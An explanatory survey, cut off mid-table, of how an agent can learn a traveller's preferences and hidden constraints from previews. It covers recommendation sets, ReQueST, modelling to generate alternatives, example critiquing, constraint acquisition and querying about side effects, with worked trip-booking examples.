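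The options with the highest average scores don't always make the best set of recommendations. The journal version, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), illustrates this with four laptops and two equally likely buyers, one who cares only about speed and one who cares only about battery life. Two of the laptops are fairly good at both and score 0.55 on average. The other two are each excellent at one and terrible at the other, and score 0.525. Showing the two specialised laptops gives buyers an expected value of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the two all-rounders, because each buyer can choose a laptop that is excellent at the one thing they care about.

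This result suits previews because the agent doesn't need a separate round of questions. Every path on the screen is a serious candidate, so the traveller can book one at any point, and if they keep looking, the agent can use their choice to decide what to show next. The agent also doesn't need to invent options. Viappiani and Boutilier show that, when users make no mistakes, some set of available options is always at least as useful as any set that includes an unavailable one.

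The proof covers only one question followed by a decision, for a fixed number of options, and doesn't guarantee the best series of questions. It doesn't account for the effort of reading the previews. It also assumes that the agent's probabilities are reasonable and that the previews don't change what the user wants.

How much noisy choices weaken the result depends on the kind of noise. If users pick each inferior option with the same small probability, the result still holds for sets of up to a given size. Under the logistic model, the best set to recommend may not be the best question to ask, but for pairs it falls short by at most 0.279/β. The shortfall is limited because users rarely choose an option much worse than the best one, and choosing a slightly worse one loses little value. With β at 0.05 per dollar, the limit is about $5.60 for pairs and $9.30 for sets of three.

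This limit isn't very reassuring when the question itself is worth only a few dollars. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, with utilities between 0 and 1 and very noisy choices, the best pair to recommend was worth 0.005 as a question, while the best question was worth 0.020. Five of the ten possible pairs were worth zero as questions, to three decimal places. Noise also makes longer lists less attractive, because each inferior option gives the user another chance to choose wrongly.

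An agent that can't put probabilities on the user's weights can use a different version of the result. The agent keeps every set of weights that fits the answers so far and chooses the options that minimise the worst possible loss. This version assumes that users never answer wrongly, so one careless click can rule out the user's real preferences.

### ReQueST: inventing trajectories to ask about

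The methods so far mostly choose from existing options. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had an agent create trajectories for the purpose of asking about them. They called the method ReQueST. It is an early example of learning what a user wants from simulated behaviour before the agent acts, and it works as follows:

1. The agent learns a world model from recorded behaviour, such as random movements.
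2. It uses the world model to construct trajectories that should be informative.
3. The user labels each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The agent repeats steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with the predictions, and only then acts.

Reddy and colleagues wanted to choose trajectories by their value of information but could not compute it. They used four substitutes, each of which produces a different kind of trajectory:

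- *Greatest uncertainty.* The networks disagree most about how the user would label it.
- *Highest predicted reward.* The networks predict that the user will like it, so a bad label exposes a mistake that the agent would otherwise have acted on.
- *Lowest predicted reward.* The networks predict that it is unsafe, which gives the user a chance to label dangers that the agent would rarely meet.
- *Greatest novelty.* It differs most from everything the user has labelled so far.

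For each of these scores J, the agent looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is how likely the trajectory is according to the world model. A high λ keeps trajectories realistic, and a low λ allows strange ones that may reveal more.

The main test was a simple navigation task. In training, the agent started near its goal and far from a trap. In testing, it started in the opposite corner, near the trap. Two comparison methods asked the user only about places the agent had visited in training, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST constructed positions inside the trap, asked the user about them, and learned to recognise every unsafe state. Its agent never entered the trap, but the chart in Leike and Reddy (2019), *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, shows that it reached the goal in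 only about 60% to 80% of tests.

The highest-reward trajectories revealed a mistake in the networks' predictions early in this task. The first examples had shown neutral places in the lower left and the goal further up and to the right, so the networks predicted that going even further in that direction would be better. The agent constructed positions in the far corner, the simulated user labelled them neutral, and the networks corrected the prediction. A travel agent could similarly preview the trip it considers ideal, in case the traveller sees a flaw.

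ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game, where its reward peaked near 1,700 while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. On a third task, it learned to recognise handwritten digits that were missing from the training environment. Removing the most uncertain trajectories hurt performance in navigation and digit recognition, while removing the lowest-reward ones hurt most in the racing game, where the agent rarely left the road by itself. Novel trajectories helped with digit recognition at first but later became repetitive and slowed learning.

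These results are weak evidence of how real users would respond, because all the users were programs that gave correct labels. Reddy and colleagues also designed the navigation task so that methods limited to the training environment would miss the trap. When training and testing began in the same place, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. Unrealistic positions were essential in navigation, but in the racing game the agent did best with realistic trajectories. Realism matters more for trips than it did in navigation, because a traveller who likes an invented flight will want to book it.

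### From learned weights to language models

ReQueST needed a world model and a set of reward networks for each environment. Language models can now do part of this work without task-specific training. REVOIR uses a language model to decide whether to ask a question. It can estimate the value of information directly, which ReQueST could not, but it considers only a few intents and questions at a time.

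Language models let an agent consider preferences that are hard to express as numbers, such as wanting a relaxed first day. But REVOIR's probabilities come from a language model's scores out of ten, whereas researchers can estimate β and check the logistic model against people's choices.

An agent could combine the two approaches. The language model would propose traveller profiles and score each simulated trip for each profile, as in the table above. Ordinary code would then use Viappiani and Boutilier's method to find the best set of previews, and update the probabilities after each choice. The result would depend heavily on the scores. If the model rated path B at 100 for every profile, the agent would have no reason to show anything else.

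### Preferences about a missing feature

None of these methods can learn a preference about something that the agent's description of a trajectory leaves out. Suppose path C costs $40 more than path B because it includes a checked bag, but the agent records only price and delay risk. The traveller wants the bag and picks C. Under the logistic model, both kinds of traveller would pick C by mistake 12% of the time, so the choice doesn't change the agent's probabilities.

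The error is worse if the missing feature is correlated with one that the agent records. If path B includes a bag and path A doesn't, the traveller may pick B for the bag, and the agent will take this as evidence that they dislike delays. An agent that started from even odds would be 99.7% sure after five such choices that a delay costs the traveller $300. It would then pay for safe connections on later trips, even for a traveller who doesn't mind waiting.

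Biyik, Huynh and colleagues, in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, note that some methods require a reward that is linear in a predefined set of features, while less structured ones need a lot of data. A more flexible formula can represent a traveller who hates long delays but doesn't mind short ones, yet it can't infer a baggage allowance from prices and delay risks. ReQueST's networks could learn from images without a list of features, but they too were limited to the information in the images. If the traveller kept choosing C over B, the agent would have reason to suspect that its model was incomplete, but it couldn't tell from the choices alone that the bag was the reason.

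## Choosing previews when nobody has listed what matters

An agent that doesn't record checked luggage may still, for some other reason, show a fare that includes a bag, and the traveller may then notice the bag. Public planners deliberately include options that differ from the cheapest one. Researchers in automated planning look for sets of plans that differ from each other, and designers of product-search tools look for options that would become the best if the user stated one more preference.

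### Giving up a little of the stated goal

*Modelling to generate alternatives*, or MGA, dates from the late 1970s. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, illustrated it with land-use planning. A planning model contains only some of the goals that matter, so a plan that scores slightly worse in the model may be much better in reality. The method works as follows:

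1. Find the best solution for the stated goal. Here it is the cheapest trip, at $400.
2. Decide how much worse an alternative may be. An allowance of 15% admits any trip up to $460.
3. Among the trips within the allowance, find the one that differs most from the first.
4. Repeat, each time looking for the trip that differs most from all those found so far.

Each new solution x is the one farthest from the earlier solutions, subject to cost(x) ≤ (1 + s) × c\*, where c\* is the lowest cost and s is the allowance.

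Suppose the agent measures difference by counting how many of timing, airport and route have changed.

| Trip | Fare | Timing | Airport | Route | Differences from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | Afternoon | Main | Via Chicago | 0 |
| B | $450 | Evening | Main | Via Chicago | 1 |
| D | $430 | Morning | Other | Via Chicago | 2 |
| E | $455 | Overnight | Other | Via Dallas | 3 |
| F | $470 | Morning | Main | Nonstop | 2 |

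The agent starts with A and adds E, which differs from A in all three respects. It then adds D rather than B, because D differs from both A and E in two respects, while B differs from A in only one. When the traveller sees E, they may realise that they don't want to go into a meeting after a night on a plane, even though nobody had listed sleep as a feature.

The search also leaves out two trips the traveller might have liked. The nonstop flight is $10 over the allowance. B, which removes the 30% risk of delay, looks almost the same as A because the agent didn't count that risk as a difference. The allowance and the measure of difference are both guesses about what matters, and the agent has to make them before hearing from the user.

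Energy planners have taken up MGA because the cheapest design for a power system may be one that nobody will accept. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, added a second search that people's reactions to the first one would guide. They tested it on a model of a carbon-neutral energy system for Portugal:

1. A computer generated 260 designs that cost at most 10% more than the cheapest. After each design, it penalised the technologies and locations that the design had relied on, which pushed the next one towards others.
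2. In real use, stakeholders would now pick their favourites, without having to explain why. For the test, the researchers invented five preferences, such as low energy imports and little use of hydrogen. For each preference, they took the 10% of designs that satisfied it best and picked one at random as the favourite.
3. The computer compared each favourite with the average design and flagged any technology whose capacity differed from the average by more than 15%. The favourite that used little hydrogen, for example, also had many solar farms and a larger grid.
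4. It then generated 270 new designs that pushed the flagged features further and varied the rest.

Lombardi and Pfenninger measured compromise by scoring every design on all five preferences with equal weight. The share of designs within 25% of the best score rose from about 1% in the first set to 18% in the second. But designs that met one of the preferences, little new infrastructure, became rarer because the second search pushes capacities to extremes.

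No real stakeholders took part, and the researchers judged the second set by the same five preferences that had produced the favourites. The test therefore shows that the search can follow up a preference nobody has named if the person's choice reflects it cleanly, which a real choice may not do. Step 3 treats everything unusual about a favourite as a possible reason for choosing it, so if the traveller picked E for its airport, the agent would look for more overnight flights through Dallas.

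### Sets of plans that differ from one another

Counting differences in timing, airport and route requires someone to choose those three features. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, propose measures that need only the plans themselves:

- *Actions.* The distance between two plans is the share of their actions that only one of them contains, or 1 − |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|. If one plan is to fly, take a train and check in, and the other is to fly, take a taxi and check in, they share two of four actions and their distance is 0.5.
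- *States.* The agent compares the situation after each step in the same way and averages the results. Visiting two museums in the opposite order leaves the actions unchanged but changes the states along the way.
- *Causal links.* A causal link records which action provides something that a later action needs. Two plans might both include a hotel booking and a letter from a friend, but one uses the booking to support a visa application and the other uses the letter. If the hotel cancels, only the first plan is in trouble.

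Nguyen and colleagues use a small calculation to explain why variety should help. Suppose that, out of five trips, two tie as the user's favorites, two tie for second best, and the user likes the fifth least. The agent shows two of them at random. If the user likes both equally, there is a 1/2 chance that they are the two favorites. If the user likes one more than the other, the chance that the pair includes a favorite rises to 3/4, because six of the eight such pairs do. The agent should therefore avoid showing two trips that the user would like equally. It can't observe this directly, so Nguyen and colleagues assume that users are less likely to be indifferent between plans that differ in their actions, states or causal links. They did not test this assumption on people.

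Their experiments show that an agent has to look for variety deliberately. On six delivery problems, they compared a planner that required a minimum distance between plans with one that made random choices until it had enough plans. When diversity was measured by the plans' actions, the first planner's sets were 4.25 times as diverse on average. On the slowest problem, it needed about three minutes per plan, while the random method needed about 100. An agent that repeatedly runs the same search to find varied trips may have a similar problem.

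When the agent knows part of what the user wants, it can choose the set more economically. Suppose it knows that only time and cost matter, but not how the user weighs them. It can score each plan as

w × time + (1 − w) × cost

where a lower score is better and w is an unknown number between 0 and 1. It then looks for the set with the lowest expected score, assuming that the user will pick whichever plan in the set suits their own w.

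The paper's example has seven plans, with these times and costs: (4, 25), (6, 22), (7, 15), (8, 20), (10, 12), (11, 14) and (12, 5). The agent can drop (8, 20), which is slower and costs more than (7, 15), and (11, 14), which is slower and costs more than (10, 12). It can also drop (6, 22) and (10, 12), because no value of w makes either of them the best. If every w is equally likely, then of the three remaining plans, (12, 5) is best for 67% of users, (4, 25) for 23% and (7, 15) for 10%. Showing only (12, 5) gives an expected score of 8.50. Adding (4, 25) improves it to 7.36, but adding (7, 15) as well improves it only to 7.32. For a business traveller whose w is certainly above 0.77, showing only (4, 25) would be enough.

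With every w equally likely, a planner that used this knowledge produced better sets in 56 of 60 test problems than one that selected only for variety. The comparison measured quality with the formula itself, so it did not test whether time and cost were the right features. If (8, 20) were the only plan with a checked bag, the agent would have dropped the one plan that could reveal the missing preference.

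### Options that would win if the user said one more thing

Some shopping tools let the user respond to examples with *critiques*, comments on what should be different, such as "closer to the university". Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, argue that people state a preference only when they can see that it might get them something better. A buyer who asks for a cheap laptop and sees only models that weigh about 3 kg may never mention weight. The tool should therefore show *suggestions* beside the best matches. By their *look-ahead principle*, a good suggestion is an option that would probably become the best match if the user stated one more preference.

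Since the tool doesn't know how strongly the user would feel about the new preference, it uses a weaker idea of "best". An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other option is at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. The tool estimates the chance that option o will become Pareto-optimal as

P(o) = 1 − Π (1 − pᵢ × δᵢ)

The product covers every attribute i about which the user has said nothing. The chance that the user has an unstated preference about attribute i is pᵢ. If they do, δᵢ is the chance that the preference would favour o over every option that now beats o, without putting o behind any option that is now level with it. Each bracket is the chance that the user has no preference about attribute i that would help o in this way, and the formula gives the chance that they have such a preference about at least one attribute.

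In the paper's example, a student looking for housing has asked only for a low rent, in Swiss francs. She would also like an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university, and option 4 would suit her best.

| Option | Rent | Type | Minutes away | Furnished | Chance of becoming Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes | Already is |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes | 0.13 |
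| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No | 0.45 |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No | 0.49 |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No | 0 |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes | 0.03 |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No | 0 |

For option 4, Viappiani and colleagues set every pᵢ to 0.5 and use δ values of 0.5 for the type, 0.2 for the distance and 0.5 for the furnishing, which gives 1 − 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.75, or 0.49. A search for variety would instead pick option 5, which differs from option 1 in every respect. But option 3 is a cheaper unfurnished apartment and option 2 is a cheaper place 32 minutes away, so the student would learn nothing useful from option 5 about what she could have.

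Option 2's score comes entirely from the possibility that the student wants to live further from the university. This is a weakness in the estimates, because the example treats that wish as just as likely as a wish to live closer. A designer can correct this by using common sense to give the wish for more distance a lower probability.

By the same principle, a travel agent would suggest a fare that costs $20 more than path A and includes a bag, if no cheaper fare includes one. It would reject another fare with the same bag for $60 more, unless that fare offered something else. The tool chooses multiple suggestions one at a time, each time adding the one that most increases the chance that at least one in the set will become Pareto-optimal.

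In simulations with 200 options, this method uncovered over 90% of hidden preferences, compared with 54% for a search for variety and 5% for random suggestions. But the simulated users followed the paper's theory and stated a preference whenever a suggestion gave them reason to, so the studies with people are more informative.

In the winter of 2004–2005, 63 students used an online version of the tool to look for housing. On average, those who saw suggestions added 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, and those who saw only the best matches added 0.64. Both groups went through about three rounds of critiques.

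Viappiani and colleagues then supervised 40 students who used two versions of the tool. One showed the six best matches, and the other showed three best matches and three suggestions. Afterwards, the students read through all 100 listings and named their real favourite. Of those who began without suggestions, 45% had found it at first and 80% after switching to the version with suggestions. Of those who began with suggestions, 72% had found it at first and 67% after switching. Since the second group didn't improve, a second attempt doesn't by itself explain the first group's improvement. The fairest comparison is probably 45% with 72%, since both figures come from a first attempt, but it is imprecise because each group had only about 20 people.

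The reason the suggestions helped is less clear. Among students who missed their favourite the first time, 83% of those who then stated more preferences found it on the second attempt, compared with 45% of the others. But a statistical test did not confirm that the extra preferences accounted for the improvement.

Students also chose housing that cost about 7% more when they had suggestions. Viappiani and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of satisfaction, since people should pay more only for something they like better. But when someone has asked for a low rent, a suggestion will usually cost more than the best match, so the higher prices may just have acted as anchors.

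### What each method needs

| Method | What the agent needs | What it assumes about the user | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGA | A stated goal, an allowance and a measure of difference | Would give up a little of the stated goal for something else | Anything that costs more than the allowance |
| Diverse plans, preferences unknown | The plans and a way to compare them | Is rarely indifferent between very different plans | A small detail that matters a lot |
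| Diverse plans, preferences partly known | The features that matter and a rough idea of their weights | Cares about nothing else | Everything else |
| Suggestions in example critiquing | The attributes of every option, and the chance that the user cares about each | Will state a preference on seeing what it could gain | Attributes that nobody recorded |

Suggestions have the best evidence from real users, but they solve an easier problem because the features they ask about are already in a database. The student had not mentioned furnishing, but the housing database had a column for it. MGA and diverse planning can, by chance, reveal a feature that appears in no database. They do so more often when that feature varies along with the ones the agent can measure.

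### Whether variety carries over to unknown features

No measure of variety can guarantee that options differ in the respect that matters, because they can differ in every recorded respect and still be alike in that one. For example, three trips with different times, airports and routes might all have non-refundable fares.

Suppose nine trips are affordable, three on each of three routes, and three of the nine include a bag. The agent has no information about bags and shows three trips. It can pick them at random or pick one from each route for variety.

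| Where the fares with bags are | Chance of showing a bag: random choice | Chance of showing a bag: one trip per route |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same route | 76% | 100% |
| One on each route | 76% | 70% |

Previewing different routes guarantees that the traveller sees an option with a bag when baggage depends on the route, as it might if a different airline flew each one. When bags are spread evenly across the routes, varied previews are slightly less likely than random ones to include a bag. The objection therefore rules out a general guarantee, but variety is still a reasonable choice where features tend to go together.

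The housing simulations fit this account. On a database of 160 real listings, the search for variety uncovered hidden preferences about as well as the simplest version of the look-ahead method. On randomly generated listings, it did much worse than the look-ahead method. Viappiani and colleagues attribute this gap to the weaker correlations between attributes in the random listings.

Some measures of difference are also better than others at producing plans that differ in other ways. When Nguyen and colleagues forced delivery plans apart by their actions, the plans were on average 1.26 times as far apart by their states and almost twice as far apart by their causal links. When they forced plans apart by their states, the distance between the actions was about half as large. For tasks like these, an agent that has to pick one measure should probably vary the actions.

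The agent can also improve its chances by showing details it didn't use to choose the previews. A real fare comes with baggage rules, refund terms and a seat width, whether or not the agent has considered them. If the preview shows only the price, timing and route, the traveller can't notice that a fare includes a bag, even when the agent happens to have chosen one that does.

### How varied a language model's options are

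A language model can propose both the options and the features that might distinguish them, but the options may be less varied than they look. Some people who tried Kim and colleagues' writing assistant, for instance, found its options rather standardised.

DimSteer, the writing tool whose sliders correspond to differences between drafts, shows more precisely what a model varies. It has a language model write 30 versions of a text and records the model's internal activations for each one. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the directions in which these activations vary most. A second model labels each direction based on texts from both ends. For an urgent message to colleagues, the labels were urgency, formality and directness.

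Mallavarapu and Gu report an earlier evaluation in which eight people made 245 requests for style changes across 20 prompts. About 73% of the method's dimensions matched something people had asked for, but these dimensions covered only 44% of the kinds of change people wanted. The evaluation used only the top two dimensions for each prompt, so the 30 versions may have varied in other useful ways. Still, people evidently care about more than the dimensions on which a model's drafts differ most. In the later study, five of the 16 writers added a dimension of their own.

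A planning agent has the same limitation. If all 30 of a model's itineraries involve flying, comparing them won't reveal that the user could take the train.

The alternative is to ask a model directly which features might matter. Mallavarapu and Gu compared the two approaches by showing eight more people the labels from DimSteer and a set that GPT-5.6 Luna had proposed for the same prompts. Participants found similar shares useful (81% for DimSteer and 84% for GPT-5.6 Luna), but they described 29% of DimSteer's labels as both useful and unexpected, compared with 17% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. The test was very small, and people saw the labels without being able to try the sliders, but it suggests that examining a model's output can reveal features that the model would not list.

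Directly proposed features can still help people a good deal. The interviewer that Popowski and colleagues built for social media feeds asked what the feed was for, then which topics belonged in it, then which qualities made a post welcome or unwelcome. It could ask someone who wanted light humour how much sarcasm they would accept. The people who most clearly preferred the resulting feed were those who had left their more particular tastes out of their first description.

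An agent could combine these approaches, although none of these studies tested the combination:

1. Ask a language model which features might matter on this trip. Separately, generate many trips and look for ways in which they differ.
2. Look up these features for real trips within a price allowance.
3. Show the best match for what the traveller has said, together with one or two trips that would become the best if one of the new features mattered.
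4. Reserve one place for a trip that differs from the others as much as possible, in case everyone has overlooked something.

The agent already has a guess about why the traveller might want the trips in step 3. The trip in step 4 is harder to learn from. If the traveller chooses the overnight flight through Dallas to the other airport, the reason could be the timing, the route, the airport, or something on the fare page that the agent never read.

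## Isolating hidden constraints

Suppose the traveller rejects the overnight flight through Dallas outright. The flight may break a latent constraint, an unstated condition that no saving elsewhere could make up for. In that case, an agent that only adjusts how much weight it gives each feature of the flight would keep offering cheaper versions of the same trip.

The agent learns more when the traveller accepts a trip than when they reject one. If they accept a trip that lands at 11 pm, uses the other airport and allows only a cabin bag, the agent can rule out three possible constraints at once. If they reject it, the agent knows only that at least one of those features, or some combination of them, is unacceptable. The agent also has to ask whether the traveller could take each trip, not just which of two they prefer, because they may prefer one even if they could take neither.

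### Finding the broken condition

The quickest method is to ask the traveller what is wrong. If they can't say, or give a reason that doesn't fit the facts, the agent can search for the cause. For example, they may have accepted one trip and rejected another that differs in eight features.

| Feature | Accepted trip | Rejected trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Arrival | 4 pm | 11 pm |
| 2. Airport | Main | Other |
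| 3. Airline | Usual one | Unfamiliar one |
| 4. Luggage | Checked bag | Cabin bag only |
| 5. Ticket | Refundable | Non-refundable |
| 6. Hotel | Central | Outside town |
| 7. Breakfast | Included | Not included |
| 8. Return | Sunday | Monday |

The agent starts with the accepted trip and swaps in half of the features from the rejected one. If the traveller accepts the result, the agent keeps those changes and adds half of the remaining ones. If they reject it, the agent undoes half of the changes it just made. If exactly one feature caused the rejection and the agent can vary them all separately, each preview halves the number of possible causes, so three previews are enough. Testing one feature at a time would take 4.4 previews on average and up to seven.

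| Preview | Features from the rejected trip | Response | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | Accepts | These four are acceptable together |
| 2 | 1 to 6 | Rejects | The ticket or the hotel is involved |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | Accepts | The hotel is involved |
| 4 | 6 only | Accepts | The hotel is a problem only in combination |
| 5 | 1, 2 and 6 | Rejects | The arrival time or the airport is involved |
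| 6 | 1 and 6 | Rejects | The problem is a late arrival at a distant hotel |

This traveller accepts a late arrival or a distant hotel, but not both, because they won't take a long taxi ride alone at night. After the third preview, an agent that assumed a single cause would wrongly conclude that the hotel was the problem. The fourth preview distinguishes between that explanation and a combination of causes, and the last two show that the other cause is the late arrival.

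The rejected trip may also break two unrelated constraints. If the traveller refuses any hotel outside town and has to be at work on Monday, the search will identify the hotel as a problem and stop before it tests the return date. The agent should finish by showing the rejected trip with only the hotel corrected. If the traveller still says no, the search continues with the features it has not ruled out. The same check can expose a careless answer that sent the search into the wrong half of the features.

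Halving is best when all the features are equally suspect. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the arrival time is to blame, and suspects the other seven equally, it should test the arrival time by itself first. It would then need about 2.4 previews on average instead of three.

### When the test trip does not exist

The search can't identify the constraint if the agent can't vary the features separately. For example, every flight that lands at 11 pm might use the other airport. For this booking, the agent doesn't need to determine which of the two the traveller objects to, since avoiding one means avoiding the other. But it should record both explanations, because the two features may not occur together on the next trip.

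Narcomey and colleagues describe the same ambiguity with their household robot. A user compares two runs. In one, the robot closes the cupboards and serves snacks before setting the table, and in the other it does neither. The user prefers the first, but that choice doesn't reveal whether they care about the cupboards, the snacks or both. The researchers therefore propose training the robot's model to give a probability for each possible explanation instead of selecting one.

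If the distinction matters, the agent can ask about part of a trip without having to invent a flight, for example, "Would landing at 11 pm be a problem if you used the main airport?"

### Learning constraints from yes and no

Research on *constraint acquisition* uses such partial questions to learn all the constraints of a problem, such as a timetable. Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues (2013), in *Constraint Acquisition via Partial Queries*, introduced a program called QuAcq, which works as follows:

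1. It starts with a list of every constraint that might apply.
2. It constructs an example that satisfies the constraints it has learned but breaks at least one candidate on the list.
3. If the user accepts the example, it deletes every candidate that the example breaks.
4. If the user rejects it, the program blanks out blocks of the example and asks again, roughly halving the block each time, until it knows which features are involved. It then uses further examples to find the exact rule, such as whether two values must be equal or different.
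5. It repeats this until no example could separate the remaining possibilities.

If an example has *n* features and the broken constraint involves *s* of them, finding those features takes at most 2 × *s* × log₂ *n* questions. For two features out of eight, the limit is 12 questions. The search for the late arrival and the distant hotel took 6.

Learning a whole problem takes far more. In the table, a program that knew the constraints supplied the answers.

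| Problem | Features | Constraints learned | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, few constraints | 50 | 12 | 196 |
| Zebra logic puzzle | 25 | 62 | 656 |
| Random, many constraints | 50 | 86 | 1,074 |
| Sudoku | 81 | 810 | 8,645 |

Small problems also take many questions. Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition*, tested a corrected version of QuAcq on a puzzle about which of four families bought which item and how they paid. It needed about 177 questions. That is too many to ask a traveller, but an agent can stop as soon as it finds an acceptable trip. When the original QuAcq stopped at the first complete solution and reused what it had learned from earlier grids, five Sudoku grids in a row took 3,859, 1,521, 687, 135 and 34 questions. An agent that books repeatedly for the same person could likewise need fewer questions over time, as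 long as the person's constraints don't change.

Fuller answers also help, according to the 2020 paper, because the program can skip the search for faulty features if the user names them, and can skip all of step 4 if the user names the broken rule.

The agent can also ask fewer questions by estimating how likely each candidate constraint is to be real. In *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023) trained a classifier during the session on the candidates the program had already confirmed or deleted, and used it to predict which of the others were real. This reduced the number of questions by up to 72%. The program tries to choose examples that break many candidates if it expects the user to accept them, and few if it expects a rejection. Suppose a preview breaks six possible constraints, each with an independent 5% chance of being real. The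 traveller has a 74% chance of accepting it, which would rule out all six. If each constraint had a 50% chance of being real, the chance of acceptance would be less than 2%, so the agent should test smaller groups.

These methods have two limits that matter for previews. A yes to part of a trip doesn't mean that a complete trip exists, so the agent still has to look for one. The real constraint must also be on the initial list. According to the 2020 paper, the original QuAcq could learn the wrong constraints if the real one was missing from the list, and the corrected version assumes that it is there.

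### Learning constraints from past choices

An agent may infer constraints without asking, by looking for attractive options that the person never takes. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume that the agent already knows the person's goal and how their environment works. They apply the logistic choice model to whole trajectories, with reward in place of utility.

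If a constraint forbids trajectories with a total probability of *m*, each remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − *m*) times as likely. After *N* independent choices that all respect the constraint, the whole record is

(1 / (1 − *m*))^N

times as likely as it was without the constraint. The method adds the constraint that raises this figure most and then looks for another.

Suppose someone who cared only about price and journey time would take an overnight flight on 60% of trips. A traveller who cares about both has taken none in three trips. That record is about 16 times as likely if they refuse overnight flights as it is if they have no constraint beyond price and time. They also haven't used an airline that price and time alone would have led them to choose on 10% of trips, but refusing that airline would make their record only 1.4 times as likely.

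The method only infers constraints that every past choice respects, so one overnight flight in an emergency would stop it from learning the ban. It also depends on the assumed goals being right. If the traveller dislikes overnight flights but would take one for a large enough saving, and the agent's reward leaves out this dislike, the agent may mistake it for a ban. Scobee and Sastry tested the approach on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle, where the goal was much simpler than in choosing a holiday. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the approach to uncertain outcomes and also estimated how much risk the person would tolerate. This would matter for a traveller who avoids short connections because they might miss the second flight.

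### Asking which side effects are allowed

Past trips contain little evidence about changes the agent might make along the way, such as cancelling a hotel or spending air miles. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies how an agent should ask about such changes. In its example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door.

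The robot divides the features of its surroundings into three groups. It may change *free* features and must never change *locked* ones. It doesn't know whether the user would object to changes in *unknown* features, so it treats them as locked until the user gives permission.

Many unknown features are not worth asking about. To find those that are, the robot first plans as if it had permission for everything. Its best route crosses the carpet. It then plans as if the carpet were off-limits, and the new best route moves a box and opens a door. It continues with other combinations until it finds no new features. One of the boxes and one of the doors never appear in any best plan, so the robot doesn't ask about them. It can also skip planning for 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features, because an earlier plan already covers them.

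If the robot can interrupt the user only once and ask about only *k* features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. The regret of a question *q* is how much better the robot could have done by asking another question *q*′ of the same size:

worst-case regret of *q* = max over *q*′ and *c* of [u(*q*′, *c*) − u(*q*, *c*)]

Here *c* is the set of changes the user would actually allow, and u(*q*, *c*) is the value of the best permitted plan after the user answers *q*.

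Suppose a slow route that changes nothing is worth 0. Opening the door allows a route worth 4, opening the door and moving a box allows one worth 7, and crossing the carpet allows one worth 10. The robot can ask about two features.

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | The user allows the door and the box only | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Carpet and box | The user allows the door and the box only | 7 − 0 = 7 |
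| Door and box | The user allows the carpet only | 10 − 0 = 10 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. Worst-case regret needs no probabilities, so it suits an agent that knows little about the user. But the robot would ask about the carpet even if almost nobody let robots walk on theirs. An agent with reasonable probabilities should usually use the value-of-information rule instead. An agent can also use worst-case regret to decide when to stop asking. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), questioning ends once the regret falls to an acceptable level.

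Zhang and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, on small grids with ten carpets. It found the best question every time and took much less computing time than an exhaustive search. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few.

A robot must know that a side effect is possible before it can ask the user about it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers a robot that doesn't know that pushing a box over a rug will dirty the rug. This robot has no reason to ask whether the user minds, and its previews would not show the dirty rug.

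In the 2018 paper, the robot always has a safe plan to fall back on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) removes that assumption. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

Their numerical example also applies to a trip. Suppose only two itineraries reach a wedding in time. Both require the traveller to miss a meeting, but one also loses them a hotel deposit and the other uses up their air miles. There is a 50% chance that they would agree to miss the meeting, and a 60% chance that they would accept each of the other two losses. Asking about the meeting first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a no rules out both itineraries. Starting with one of the other losses takes 2.24, even though the traveller is more likely to accept it.

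### Wishes that cannot hold together

If the traveller refuses to miss the meeting, the agent should explain what makes the trip impossible. A *conflict set* is a group of requirements that no available plan can meet together, but removing any one makes the rest achievable. For the wedding trip, refusing to miss the meeting is a conflict set by itself. Refusing to lose the deposit and refusing to use the air miles together form another. The 2020 paper uses these sets, under the name *irreducible infeasible sets*, to choose the robot's questions.

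The agent can also show the user conflict sets. Suppose another traveller wants to pay at most $450, land by 5 pm, fly nonstop and leave after 9 am. Only three trips are available.

| Trip | Fare | Leaves | Lands | Route | Wishes it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
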